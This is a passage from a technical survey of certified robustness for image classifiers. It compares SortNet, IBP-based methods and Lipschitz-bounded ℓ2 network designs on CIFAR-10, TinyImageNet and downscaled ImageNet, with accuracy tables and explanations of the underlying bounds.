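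Such a neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which means its output cannot change by more than the largest change to any input. Suppose the stored pattern is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the inputs are (0.3, 0.4, 0.6). The differences are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the output is 0.5 plus b. If an attacker changes each input by up to 0.03, each difference also changes by up to 0.03, so the largest difference stays between 0.47 and 0.53, however many inputs the neuron has.

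The same reasoning extends to the whole network:

1. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no output of the first layer changes by more than ε.
2. To the second layer, this is again an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε at most, so its outputs also change by no more than ε.
3. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that no class score changes by more than ε.

An attack can therefore lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's by at most ε each. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, the prediction cannot change. At radius 8/255, the lead must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. Unlike interval bounds in a ReLU network, this limit on score changes does not grow with depth.

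Training is harder because only the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so the gradient for each image reaches just one of the neuron's weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced this sparse gradient with a smoothed approximation and adapted the initial weights, normalisation and weight decay to the new neurons. With an ordinary two-layer network on top, their distance network reached 35.42% certified accuracy, compared with the previous best of 33.38%. Retuned IBP now has about the same certified accuracy.

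### SortNet

Limiting each neuron's absolute weights to a total of 1 also makes an ordinary layer 1-Lipschitz. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, explain why such networks perform badly under ℓ∞ perturbations. Their argument uses simple logical functions such as OR, which is 1 if any of its d inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0.

A neuron that weights its d inputs equally and stays within the weight limit can at best average them. The average is 0 when every input is off and 1/d when one is on, so the best threshold is 1/(2d). An attacker who raises every input by ε raises the average by ε, so the guarantee extends only to a radius of 1/(2d). For 100 inputs that is 0.005, much less than 8/255 (about 0.031). The maximum of the inputs is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a neuron that takes the maximum has a guarantee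 up to ½ for any number of inputs.

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on networks built from norm-limited layers and element-wise activations. For any non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many of its d inputs are on, there is a dataset on which no such network, however deep, can guarantee a radius above 1/(2d). Networks that can compute order statistics, such as the largest or third-largest of their inputs, avoid this limit. Two layers of distance neurons can represent any Boolean function.

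SortNet, the network they built on this result, uses more than the largest difference. Each neuron sorts the differences |xᵢ − wᵢ| from largest to smallest, d₍₁₎, d₍₂₎ and so on, and takes a weighted sum:

u(x) = (1 − ρ) · (d₍₁₎ + ρ · d₍₂₎ + ρ² · d₍₃₎ + …)

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no input changes by more than ε, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than ε. The weights are positive and add up to no more than 1, so their sum cannot change by more than ε either, and the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. With ρ = 0 only the largest difference counts, and the neuron is the 2021 distance neuron again. With ρ = 0.85 the largest difference has a weight of 15%, and the ten largest together have about 80%.

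Sorting thousands of differences for every neuron would be slow, but training can instead drop each difference with probability ρ and take the largest of the rest. The third-largest difference is the output only if the two above it are dropped and it is kept, which happens with probability ρ²(1 − ρ). This is exactly its weight in the sum, so the output is correct on average. Training then takes about as much computation as for an ordinary network. Dropping differences at random probably also eases the problem of sparse gradients, since different weights determine the output on different occasions.

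SortNet reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as CC-Dist's, but its certified accuracy is more than five points higher. That certified accuracy also exceeds AD-CERT's 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so even a perfect verifier could not certify AD-CERT on as many images. The PGD-trained CNN7 scored 35.93% under attack.

### Distance networks at smaller radii

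SortNet loses this advantage at 2/255, where CC-Dist is 13.87 points ahead in clean accuracy and 7.49 in certified accuracy. SortNet is also far behind on TinyImageNet, where the standard radius is even smaller. Melis and colleagues point to the non-smooth outputs and sparse gradients of such architectures, but those difficulties exist at every radius, so they do not explain why SortNet does well at 8/255 and badly at 2/255.

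A more likely reason is that SortNet's constraint is built into the network, while ReLU methods can adjust theirs. When the radius shrinks, ReLU methods can give interval bounds much less weight. CC-Dist, for example, uses α = 0.5 at 8/255 and α = 0.01 at 2/255. SortNet needs a smaller margin between its top two class scores at a smaller radius, but every neuron must still be 1-Lipschitz. Going from 8/255 to 2/255 raises CC-Dist's clean accuracy by 26.41 points and SortNet's by 12.88.

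The type of layer may also affect accuracy. According to Altstidl and colleagues, SortNet and the earlier distance networks consist largely of fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. CNN7's convolutions apply the same small filters across the whole image, which usually works better for photographs. A weaker architecture would reduce accuracy only slightly at 8/255, where robustness already rules out many useful features, and more at smaller radii, where those features remain available. No published experiment separates this effect from that of the Lipschitz constraint.

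### Training on generated data

Images from diffusion models had greatly improved adversarial training, and Altstidl and colleagues tested whether such images would also improve certified networks. They retrained four Lipschitz-bounded designs: SortNet and an improved distance network (ℓ∞-dist Net) at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and LOT and GloroNet at ℓ2 radius 36/255. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. They tried seven amounts of generated data, from 50,000 to 10 million images. Whatever the amount, each epoch contained 50,000 images, 70% of them generated.

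The table shows the ℓ∞ results. Each right-hand pair comes from the amount of generated data that gave the highest certified accuracy.

| Network | Epochs | Clean, real data only | Certified, real data only | Clean, with generated data | Certified, with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 800 | 57.34% | 34.25% | 61.04% | 36.98% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 57.19% | 34.00% | 62.02% | 37.53% |
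| SortNet, ρ = 0.85 | 3,000 | 53.38% | 39.72% | 53.29% | 41.32% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0.85 | 6,000 | 53.36% | 39.05% | 52.41% | 40.70% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0 | 3,000 | 56.09% | 37.44% | 54.36% | 41.71% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0 | 6,000 | 54.81% | 36.50% | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The best certified accuracy, 41.78%, is 1.39 points above SortNet's published result, and clean accuracy is 0.09 points lower. The paper also reports a 3.95-point gain, which is from the ℓ2 experiments, but its introduction lists the two gains in the wrong order. Generated data had a larger effect when the same network was compared with ρ = 0 and 6,000 epochs, raising certified accuracy by 5.28 points and leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. Much of that gain made up for the loss from setting ρ to 0, which made SortNet overfit when trained only on real images.

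With generated data, SortNet gained certified accuracy by becoming more stable on all images, including those it misclassified. About 2,070 of the 10,000 test images had a wrong answer that provably stayed the same throughout the radius, up from about 1,270 without generated data.

With a million generated images, ℓ∞-dist Net reached 62.02% clean and 37.53% certified accuracy, beating CC-Dist by 6.84 and 2.48 points. It closes about 32% of the clean-accuracy gap between retuned IBP and the undefended CNN7, twice CC-Dist's share. That comparison favours ℓ∞-dist Net, because neither CNN7 was trained on generated data.

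Increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million raised the certified accuracy of SortNet with ρ = 0 only from 41.76% to 41.78%, whereas adversarially trained networks continue to improve beyond a million. All these figures come from single runs because the whole study already took about 5,000 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, generated data raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28% and its clean accuracy from 24.93% to 27.58%.

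Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated data with MTL-IBP. With 10 million images and 260 epochs, certified accuracy fell from 35.08% to zero, while clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.82%. They concluded that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data.

Another possible explanation is that the schedule that gradually raises the training radius stretched with the dataset, so training ended long before the radius reached 8/255. That would explain why doubling the number of epochs postponed the collapse until there was about twice as much data. In preliminary results, clean accuracy was 79.31% with 500,000 generated images and 260 epochs, and 79.10% with a million images and 520 epochs. The final networks were also very accurate on clean images, and a simple PGD attack often defeated them quickly, which fits this explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what generated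 data could do for ReLU networks.

SortNet's 40.39% is the highest certified accuracy at this radius in the two comparisons of methods from 2026, one by De Palma and the other by Melis and colleagues. De Palma notes that generated data can improve on it.

### Explanations for the stall

One explanation is that interval bounds restrict a network more as the radius grows. The first layer's intervals are four times as wide at 8/255 as at 2/255, and the difference can grow in later layers. Training must therefore suppress more of the network's features to keep the final intervals narrow.

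The distillation experiments support this indirectly. At each radius, Melis and colleagues used the same teacher to train students with and without the interval part of AD-CERT's loss.

| Measure | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on interval bounds, α | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Clean accuracy without interval bounds | 88.64% | 77.08% |
| Clean accuracy with interval bounds | 79.21% | 53.49% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | 9.43 points | 23.59 points |
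| Loss of accuracy under AutoAttack | 5.24 points | 5.18 points |

Interval bounds reduce clean accuracy two and a half times as much at this radius as at the smaller one, but they reduce accuracy under attack no more. When Altstidl and colleagues lowered α, the weight on interval bounds, from 0.5 to 0.05 for MTL-IBP, clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to about 65%, but certified accuracy fell from 35.08% to about 29%. The lower-α figures are preliminary because verification did not finish within a day. The need for a high α would explain why the newer methods give such similar results at this radius, since with so much weight on interval bounds they all resemble plain IBP.

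De Palma offers a different explanation, that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime". The evidence is that SortNet's certified accuracy is about five points higher and that distillation, which helped at smaller radii, did not raise certified accuracy at 8/255. But SortNet differs from CNN7 in its layers, training and method of proof as well as in its neurons, so its lead does not show that ReLUs cause CNN7's lower certified accuracy.

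The evidence against a limit on ReLU networks in general is also weak. The EDAC-trained CNN7, a ReLU network, has 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the best SortNet's certified accuracy. But accuracy under attack can overestimate robustness, so CNN7's true robust accuracy may be lower than SortNet's. The theorem about OR covers networks whose layers are each 1-Lipschitz, so it does not apply to CNN7. Zhang and colleagues cite a more relevant result, that on some simple datasets interval bounds cannot certify enough robustness for any ReLU network. If something similar holds for CIFAR-10, the limit comes from combining ReLUs with interval bounds, and the two explanations are largely the same.

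Ambiguous images explain little of the stall in certified accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations of this size can make some images unrecognisable, but people still classified about 90% of the perturbed images correctly, more than twice the best certified accuracy.

With ρ = 0.85 and no generated data, SortNet reached only about 58% clean accuracy on its own training images, so overfitting is not its main problem. A larger network might learn more, but Altstidl and colleagues did not test larger ℓ∞ networks, because the compute needed for fully connected layers grows with the square of their width.

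## TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet at radius 1/255

To test whether certified training works on harder problems than CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, researchers use TinyImageNet, which has 200, and ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels, which has 1,000. The standard ℓ∞ radius for both is 1/255. Their images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so changing every value by 1/255 gives a perturbation with the same ℓ2 length as changing every CIFAR-10 value by 2/255.

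### The first results

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with a meaningful certified accuracy on ImageNet. They trained a WideResNet with 8 million parameters in three ways:

| Training | Clean | Under PGD attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.68 percentage points, and IBP lowered it by 35.20. IBP's certified accuracy was low, at 6.13%, but always predicting the same class would score only 0.1%. The 6.13% was computed with interval bounds alone, because an exact solver was too slow for a network with 1.8 million neurons. A better verifier might have certified more images.

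Two years later, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) reported results on TinyImageNet in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* and found no earlier ones in the literature. They used a version of CROWN-IBP. The original method computed a separate linear bound on the correct class's margin over each other class, so the time and memory needed for the bounds grew in proportion to the number of classes. Training with the original method took up to nine times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ran out of memory on TinyImageNet.

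Their solution, loss fusion, uses the fact that cross-entropy depends on the leads only through a single sum:

L = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

where mⱼ is the correct class's lead over rival j. Bounding the sum directly takes one calculation, however many classes there are. With loss fusion, training on TinyImageNet took about three to five times as long as ordinary training.

### What more classes do to the bounds

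Loss fusion solves the training-time problem, but more classes also make images harder to certify. A verifier must prove that the correct class scores higher than 199 others on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet, compared with nine on CIFAR-10, and a single loose bound can prevent a proof. With so many classes, some are also likely to look alike. The correct class then scores only slightly higher than the next one, so even a slightly loose bound can make certification fail.

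The training loss also grows with the number of classes. Suppose interval bounds show that the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 3, which is enough to certify the image. The upper bound on the loss is then 0.37 with ten classes, 2.39 with 200 and 3.93 with 1,000. With many classes, training therefore keeps pushing toward larger margins or narrower intervals on images that are already certified.

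### TinyImageNet from 2020 to 2026

The retuned figures again come from Mao and colleagues, who used CNN7 throughout. The published CROWN-IBP figures are for a WideResNet.

| Year | Method | Clean, published | Certified, published | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 27.82% | 15.86% | 28.44% | 22.14% |
| 2021 | IBP | 25.92% | 17.87% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
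| 2022 | SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% | – | – |
| 2023 | SABR | 28.85% | 20.46% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| 2023 | TAPS | 28.34% | 20.82% | 28.64% | 21.58% |
| 2023 | STAPS | 28.98% | 22.16% | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 26.09% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| 2024 | Exp-IBP | 38.71% | 26.18% | – | – |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, mean of six runs | 41.31% | 26.45% | – | – |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 43.86% | 27.61% | – | – |
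| 2026 | IBP-R with a teacher, mean of four runs | 44.19% | 27.02% | – | – |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | – | – |

The undefended CNN7 has 47.96% clean accuracy, so most of the same-network gap has closed:

| Method | Gap to undefended CNN7 | Share of IBP's gap closed | Gap to PGD-trained CNN7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 21.19 points | – | 20.01 points |
| SABR, retuned | 17.38 points | 18% | 16.20 points |
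| MTL-IBP, retuned | 11.99 points | 43% | 10.81 points |
| AD-CERT | 7.90 points | 63% | 6.72 points |
| CC-Dist | 4.10 points | 81% | 2.92 points |

On CIFAR-10, CC-Dist closed 59% of the gap at radius 2/255 and 16% at 8/255. Its certified accuracy on TinyImageNet is 7.79 points higher than IBP's.

Much of the progress came from giving interval bounds less weight. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 17.09 points higher than retuned IBP's. Exp-IBP, the most accurate of the 2024 methods on clean images, is about 12 points above IBP. The CC-IBP networks that De Palma trained in 2026, after lowering the weight α from 0.01 to 0.003, are 2.60 points above Exp-IBP. Adding a teacher, which turns CC-IBP into CC-Dist, contributed the last 2.55 points.

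SABR improved in a similar way without any change to the method. With boxes only 0.4% as wide as the full region, De Palma's SABR networks averaged 41.13% clean and 26.46% certified accuracy, far above the original results. Kaulen and colleagues also retuned MTL-IBP with a smaller α and gained about two points in both clean and certified accuracy. That would put its certified accuracy at or above AD-CERT's.

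CC-Dist's certified accuracy again depends on the set-up. In the controlled comparison from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, CC-Dist had 43.79% clean accuracy, almost exactly De Palma's figure, but only 23.57% certified accuracy. AD-CERT had 41.38% clean accuracy and 27.68% certified accuracy.

At this radius, adversarial training alone can make a network partly verifiable. De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for CC-Dist's adversarially trained teacher and 32.6% for the student. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified only 1.2% for the teacher.

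### Why the remaining gap looks small

The 4.10-point gap on TinyImageNet is only weak evidence that certification lowers clean accuracy slightly, because the undefended CNN7 is a weak baseline that misclassifies more than half of the images.

The best undefended accuracy on TinyImageNet is very likely well above 47.96%. Without defences, the WideResNet from 2018 correctly classified 51.16% of 64×64 ImageNet images, choosing among 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet uses only 200 of those classes, which normally makes classification much easier. The WideResNet had about 13 times as many training images, but the best-available baseline allows any training data.

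The calculation below shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Only the first baseline is a measured accuracy, and the others are hypothetical.

| Undefended baseline | CC-Dist's gap | Share of IBP's gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 47.96% (CNN7) | 4.10 points | 81% |
| 60% | 16.14 points | 51% |
| 70% | 26.14 points | 40% |
| 80% | 36.14 points | 32% |

CC-Dist's improvement over IBP is 17.09 points in every row. A stronger baseline makes that improvement a smaller share of a larger gap.

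As on CIFAR-10, part of the accuracy difference between CNN7 and a stronger network is due to certification, because a much larger network would be too slow to verify. The same-network gap omits this part, which was 8.23 points on CIFAR-10 and is probably larger on TinyImageNet, where CNN7 does much worse.

### ImageNet at 64×64 pixels

All these results use the full validation set, except the 2018 IBP figures, which use 10,000 images. De Palma and colleagues produced the SABR result in the paper that introduced Exp-IBP.

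| Year | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 14.79% | 9.54% |
| 2024 | SABR | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| 2024 | Exp-IBP | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, mean of six runs | 26.41% | 13.56% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Clean accuracy has risen by 12.66 points since 2018 and certified accuracy has more than doubled, although better verifiers may explain some of the second gain. Most of the clean-accuracy gap remains:

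- Adversarially trained CNN7 (CC-Dist's teacher): 40.30% − 28.62% = 11.68 points
- Undefended WideResNet from 2018: 51.16% − 28.62% = 22.54 points

Research since 2018 has closed 36% of the original clean-accuracy gap between IBP and the undefended WideResNet. The WideResNet is small by current standards, so the gap to the best network available for these images is probably wider than 22.54 points.

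Using a CNN7 baseline understates the loss in clean accuracy here too. The adversarially trained WideResNet from 2018 had 48.48% clean accuracy, 8.18 points more than CC-Dist's teacher. Using the WideResNet as the baseline instead of the teacher increases CC-Dist's gap from 11.68 points to 19.86.

Students also lose much more accuracy on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet. The CC-Dist figures below are from the first of the six runs.

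| Method and dataset | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Teacher, under AutoAttack | Student, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, TinyImageNet | 47.18% | 43.78% | 34.17% | 32.30% |
| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% |
| CC-Dist, ImageNet | 40.30% | 28.17% | 25.34% | 17.87% |

The CC-Dist student lost 3.40 points of clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and 12.13 on ImageNet, although the radius, image size and α were the same. One possible reason is the amount of training data. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so CNN7 probably overfits, and restricting it with interval bounds may do little harm. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class and five times as many classes. A network as small as CNN7 probably needs all its capacity to learn them, so the same restriction lowers accuracy more.

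Certified accuracy is also a smaller share of clean accuracy on the datasets with more classes. De Palma's verifier certified 79% of the images that CC-Dist classified correctly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 63% on TinyImageNet and 49% on 64×64 ImageNet, both at 1/255.

In De Palma's comparison of students with their teachers, the ImageNet student has a certified accuracy of 5.6%, much lower than its 13.96% on all 50,000 images, because the comparison covers only the first 500. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the first 500 images are not representative, perhaps because the dataset stores its images in class order.

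### Network size and verification time

A larger network might recover some of the lost accuracy. When Xu and colleagues trained several architectures on TinyImageNet with the same method, CNN7 reached 21.58% clean and 12.69% certified accuracy, while a WideResNet reached 27.82% and 15.86%. The WideResNet had no advantage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best architecture for ten classes may therefore be a poor choice for 200 or 1,000, but most later work kept CNN7. For ImageNet, De Palma changed only the last hidden layer, doubling its outputs to 1,024 so that features would outnumber classes.

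Verification makes it difficult to use anything larger. De Palma's ImageNet networks took about four days to train and up to 12 days to verify on one GPU. Most of the verification time was probably spent on images the verifier could not decide. In the first CC-Dist run, about 1,955 images survived AutoAttack but were not certified. If each used the full 600 seconds allowed, together they would take 13.6 days, close to the actual time.

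Allowing more time to verify each image would probably not help much. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 250 seconds per image did not change which settings gave the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

The computation required also limits how many experiments researchers can run. De Palma's six CC-Dist and six CC-IBP networks for ImageNet would have needed about 190 days of processor time, at 16 days each. De Palma did not test the other distillation methods on ImageNet because of the computation required, and Melis and colleagues did not test AD-CERT on it. The earlier ImageNet results are single runs. Even with six runs, the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 27.68% to 29.56%, and its lower end is only 0.32 points above the upper end of CC-IBP's.

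### Does certified training scale to ImageNet?

Gowal and colleagues presented their 2018 network as evidence that IBP scales to ImageNet, and Xu and colleagues made a similar claim for loss fusion. Both claims were right about how much computation training requires.

Verification has not scaled as well. The exact solver available in 2018 could not handle the WideResNet, and the more accurate certified networks that followed are mostly versions of CNN7, a design researchers also use for MNIST.

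The accuracies are also too low for most practical uses. Averaged over six runs, CC-Dist correctly classifies fewer than three in ten ImageNet images, and only about one in seven are both correctly classified and proven robust. These figures are for images downscaled to 64×64 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the smallest standard radius.

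## Lipschitz-bounded networks under ℓ2 perturbations

Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid branch and bound's slow search for proofs. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certified one on the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. They used only the network's class scores and an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input.

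### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives an image x. The network has Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm if, for every image and every perturbation,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

Suppose y is the top-scoring class and j is a rival. An attacker with radius ε wants to lower y's score by some amount a and raise j's by some amount b. The whole list of scores can move by at most Lε, so a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². Within that limit, a + b is largest when both equal Lε/√2, and the attacker then closes a distance of √2·L·ε. The prediction is therefore safe within

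radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L)

The margin is the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, the margin must exceed √2·ε to certify a prediction at ℓ2 radius ε, compared with 2ε for SortNet under ℓ∞.

Most designs fix L at 1, and the standard radii then translate into these margins:

| ℓ2 radius | As a decimal | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
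| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.20 |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.40 |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.60 |

If the top two scores are 0.75 and 0.40, the margin is 0.35 and the certified radius is 0.35/√2 ≈ 0.247, or about 63/255. If the predicted label is correct, the image counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 but not at 72/255. One pass through the network is enough to check every radius, so the certified accuracies in an ℓ2 table usually describe a single network, whereas ℓ∞ researchers usually train a new one for each radius.

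A large margin certifies only a small radius if L is also large. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten doesn't increase the certified radius, because L also grows tenfold.

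### Why ordinary layers give useless bounds

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers multiply the constants of its layers instead. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any input, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but usually a very loose one. Consider a layer that doubles its first input and halves its second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1. With L = 1,000,000, certifying an image at 36/255 would require a margin of about 200,000.

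Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, give the same explanation for real networks, where the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most. As a remedy, they also consider dividing each layer's weights by its Lipschitz constant after training. This reduces L to 1 but shrinks the scores and margins by the same overall factor.

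An orthogonal layer avoids the problem because its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it preserves the length of every input, whatever its direction. A stack of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth. Gradients also keep their length when backpropagated through these layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

The other layers must also respect the Lipschitz bound. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards negative values, so many designs instead use MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs and keeps all their values. Leino and colleagues gained several percentage points of certified accuracy from this change alone. Batch normalisation rescales its inputs, so most 1-Lipschitz designs leave it out.

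Convolutions are hard to make orthogonal because an orthogonal filter matrix does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution, and the matrix for the whole convolution is very large. For 64 channels on a 32×32 image, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns. If the convolution wraps around the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits it into 1,024 separate 64×64 matrices, one per frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if each of these matrices is orthogonal.

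### Cayley and SOC

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used this split to build an orthogonal convolution from unrestricted weights V. They first form A = V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. The Cayley transform then turns A into an orthogonal matrix:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

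Training adjusts V without constraints, and W is orthogonal for any value of V. In the Fourier domain, the calculation uses complex numbers, and the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose.

Trockman and Kolter compared several layers in one small network, averaging five runs. Dividing the weights by their spectral norm gave 71.69% clean accuracy and 55.71% certified accuracy at 36/255. Cayley layers, which are orthogonal, gave 75.33% and 59.16%. BCOP, an orthogonal convolution from 2019, gave 75.11% and 58.29%, and a cruder method that only orthogonalises the reshaped filters gave 74.47% and 57.50%. All three orthogonalisation methods were clearly better than rescaling, and the choice among them mattered much less. The Cayley network had 65.13% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a perfect proof method could have added at most six points to its certified accuracy.

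Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced the same year, start from the same kind of A but use the matrix exponential:

W = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

SOC works directly on the image without a Fourier transform. Each extra term in its series requires another convolution, both in training and at test time, and cutting the series short leaves W only approximately orthogonal. In later comparisons, the SOC network has 76.3% clean and 62.6% certified accuracy, 1.7 and 1.2 points above the Cayley network.

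### AOL and SLL

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) drop the requirement of exact orthogonality. They take any weight matrix P and shrink its columns just enough to guarantee a constant of at most 1:

W = PD, with Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

D is a diagonal matrix, and the sum measures how much column i overlaps with every column, including itself. For example, if P has two columns of length 1, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6, so each sum is 1.6 and AOL divides both columns by √1.6. The resulting layer preserves length in one direction but halves it in another. If the columns were at right angles, each sum would be 1 and AOL would leave them unchanged.

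Overlapping columns reduce the range of scores, which makes large margins harder to reach, so training moves the weights towards orthogonality without any explicit constraint. The formula needs no iteration or matrix inversion and applies to both fully connected and convolutional layers.

SLL, by Araujo and colleagues in 2023, applies a similar rescaling to a residual layer, one that adds a correction to its input:

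f(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

T is a diagonal matrix with entries Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ, where each qᵢ is a positive scaling factor. In the simplest case, W is a single column w of length 1, and T equals 1. The ReLU is off on one side of the plane wᵀx + b = 0, so the layer leaves inputs there unchanged. It reflects inputs from the other side across the plane. The layer therefore folds the input space along the plane, which never moves two points further apart.

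AOL and SLL raised certified accuracy mainly at the larger radii. At a radius of 108/255, the Cayley, SOC and other networks published up to 2022 had certified accuracies of 32% to 38%, while AOL reached 49.0% and SLL 47.1%. Both had lower clean accuracy than the Cayley network.

### GloRo's extra class

Leino and colleagues left the layers unconstrained. Their GloRo networks use the product of the layers' constants, the very bound that is useless after ordinary training, but make it part of the network during training. They add one more class to the output, whose score is

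F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ(x) + √2 · L · ε

The extra class's score is the score the runner-up class would have if an attacker closed the margin as far as the Lipschitz bound L allows. The image is certified if the top class scores higher than the extra class. With L = 1 and top two scores of 0.75 and 0.40, the prediction is certified at radius 36/255, where the extra class scores 0.60, but not at 72/255, where it scores 0.80.

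Training treats the extra class as always wrong, so the loss is high for any image that the network misclassifies or cannot certify. Reducing L is one way to lower this loss. On CIFAR-10, the bound fell to 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of an ordinarily trained network.

GloRo reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 60.1% and 50.9% for Wong and colleagues' older convex relaxation. An undefended network with GloRo's architecture reached 85.7% clean accuracy, which is 8.7 points above GloRo and more than 25 points above the convex relaxation.

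GloRo still lost some certificates because its upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant was loose. A search for the inputs on which the network changes fastest showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. If it were exactly 11.0, using it in place of L would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%. Requiring L to hold over the whole input space need not lose more certificates, even though each certificate only needs to hold near one image. Leino and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of images that one classifier can certify using local constants, another classifier gives the same answers and can certify them all with a single global constant. The proof shows only that this second classifier exists, and training may not find it.

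### LiResNet's linear residual block

Residual connections make very deep ordinary networks trainable, but they make the Lipschitz constant hard to bound tightly. If a block computes x + f(x), the usual bound on its constant is 1 plus the constant of f. For twelve blocks in which f has a constant of 1, the overall bound is 2¹² = 4,096.

LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and colleagues published in 2023, takes the non-linear function out of the residual branch and puts it after the block. What remains is linear:

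x + Wx = (I + W)x

The block is now a single matrix, I + W, whose spectral norm is easy to estimate directly. If W = −0.5I, for example, adding the two branches' Lipschitz constants gives 1.5, while the true constant of I + W is 0.5. As in GloRo, a term in the training loss keeps the product of the blocks' constants small. Without extra data, an 83-million-parameter version reached 81.0% clean and 69.8% certified accuracy. The best earlier network, a refined version of SOC, reached 79.1% and 66.5%.

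Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, tightened the bound for blocks that keep their non-linear part. They rewrote ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 and merged the linear half with the rest of the block. For x − 2·ReLU(x), adding the constants of the two branches gives 1 + 2 = 3. With ReLU rewritten, the linear parts cancel and leave −|x|, whose constant is 1.

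### BRO's reflector

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, returned to exactly orthogonal layers. Their BRO layer uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

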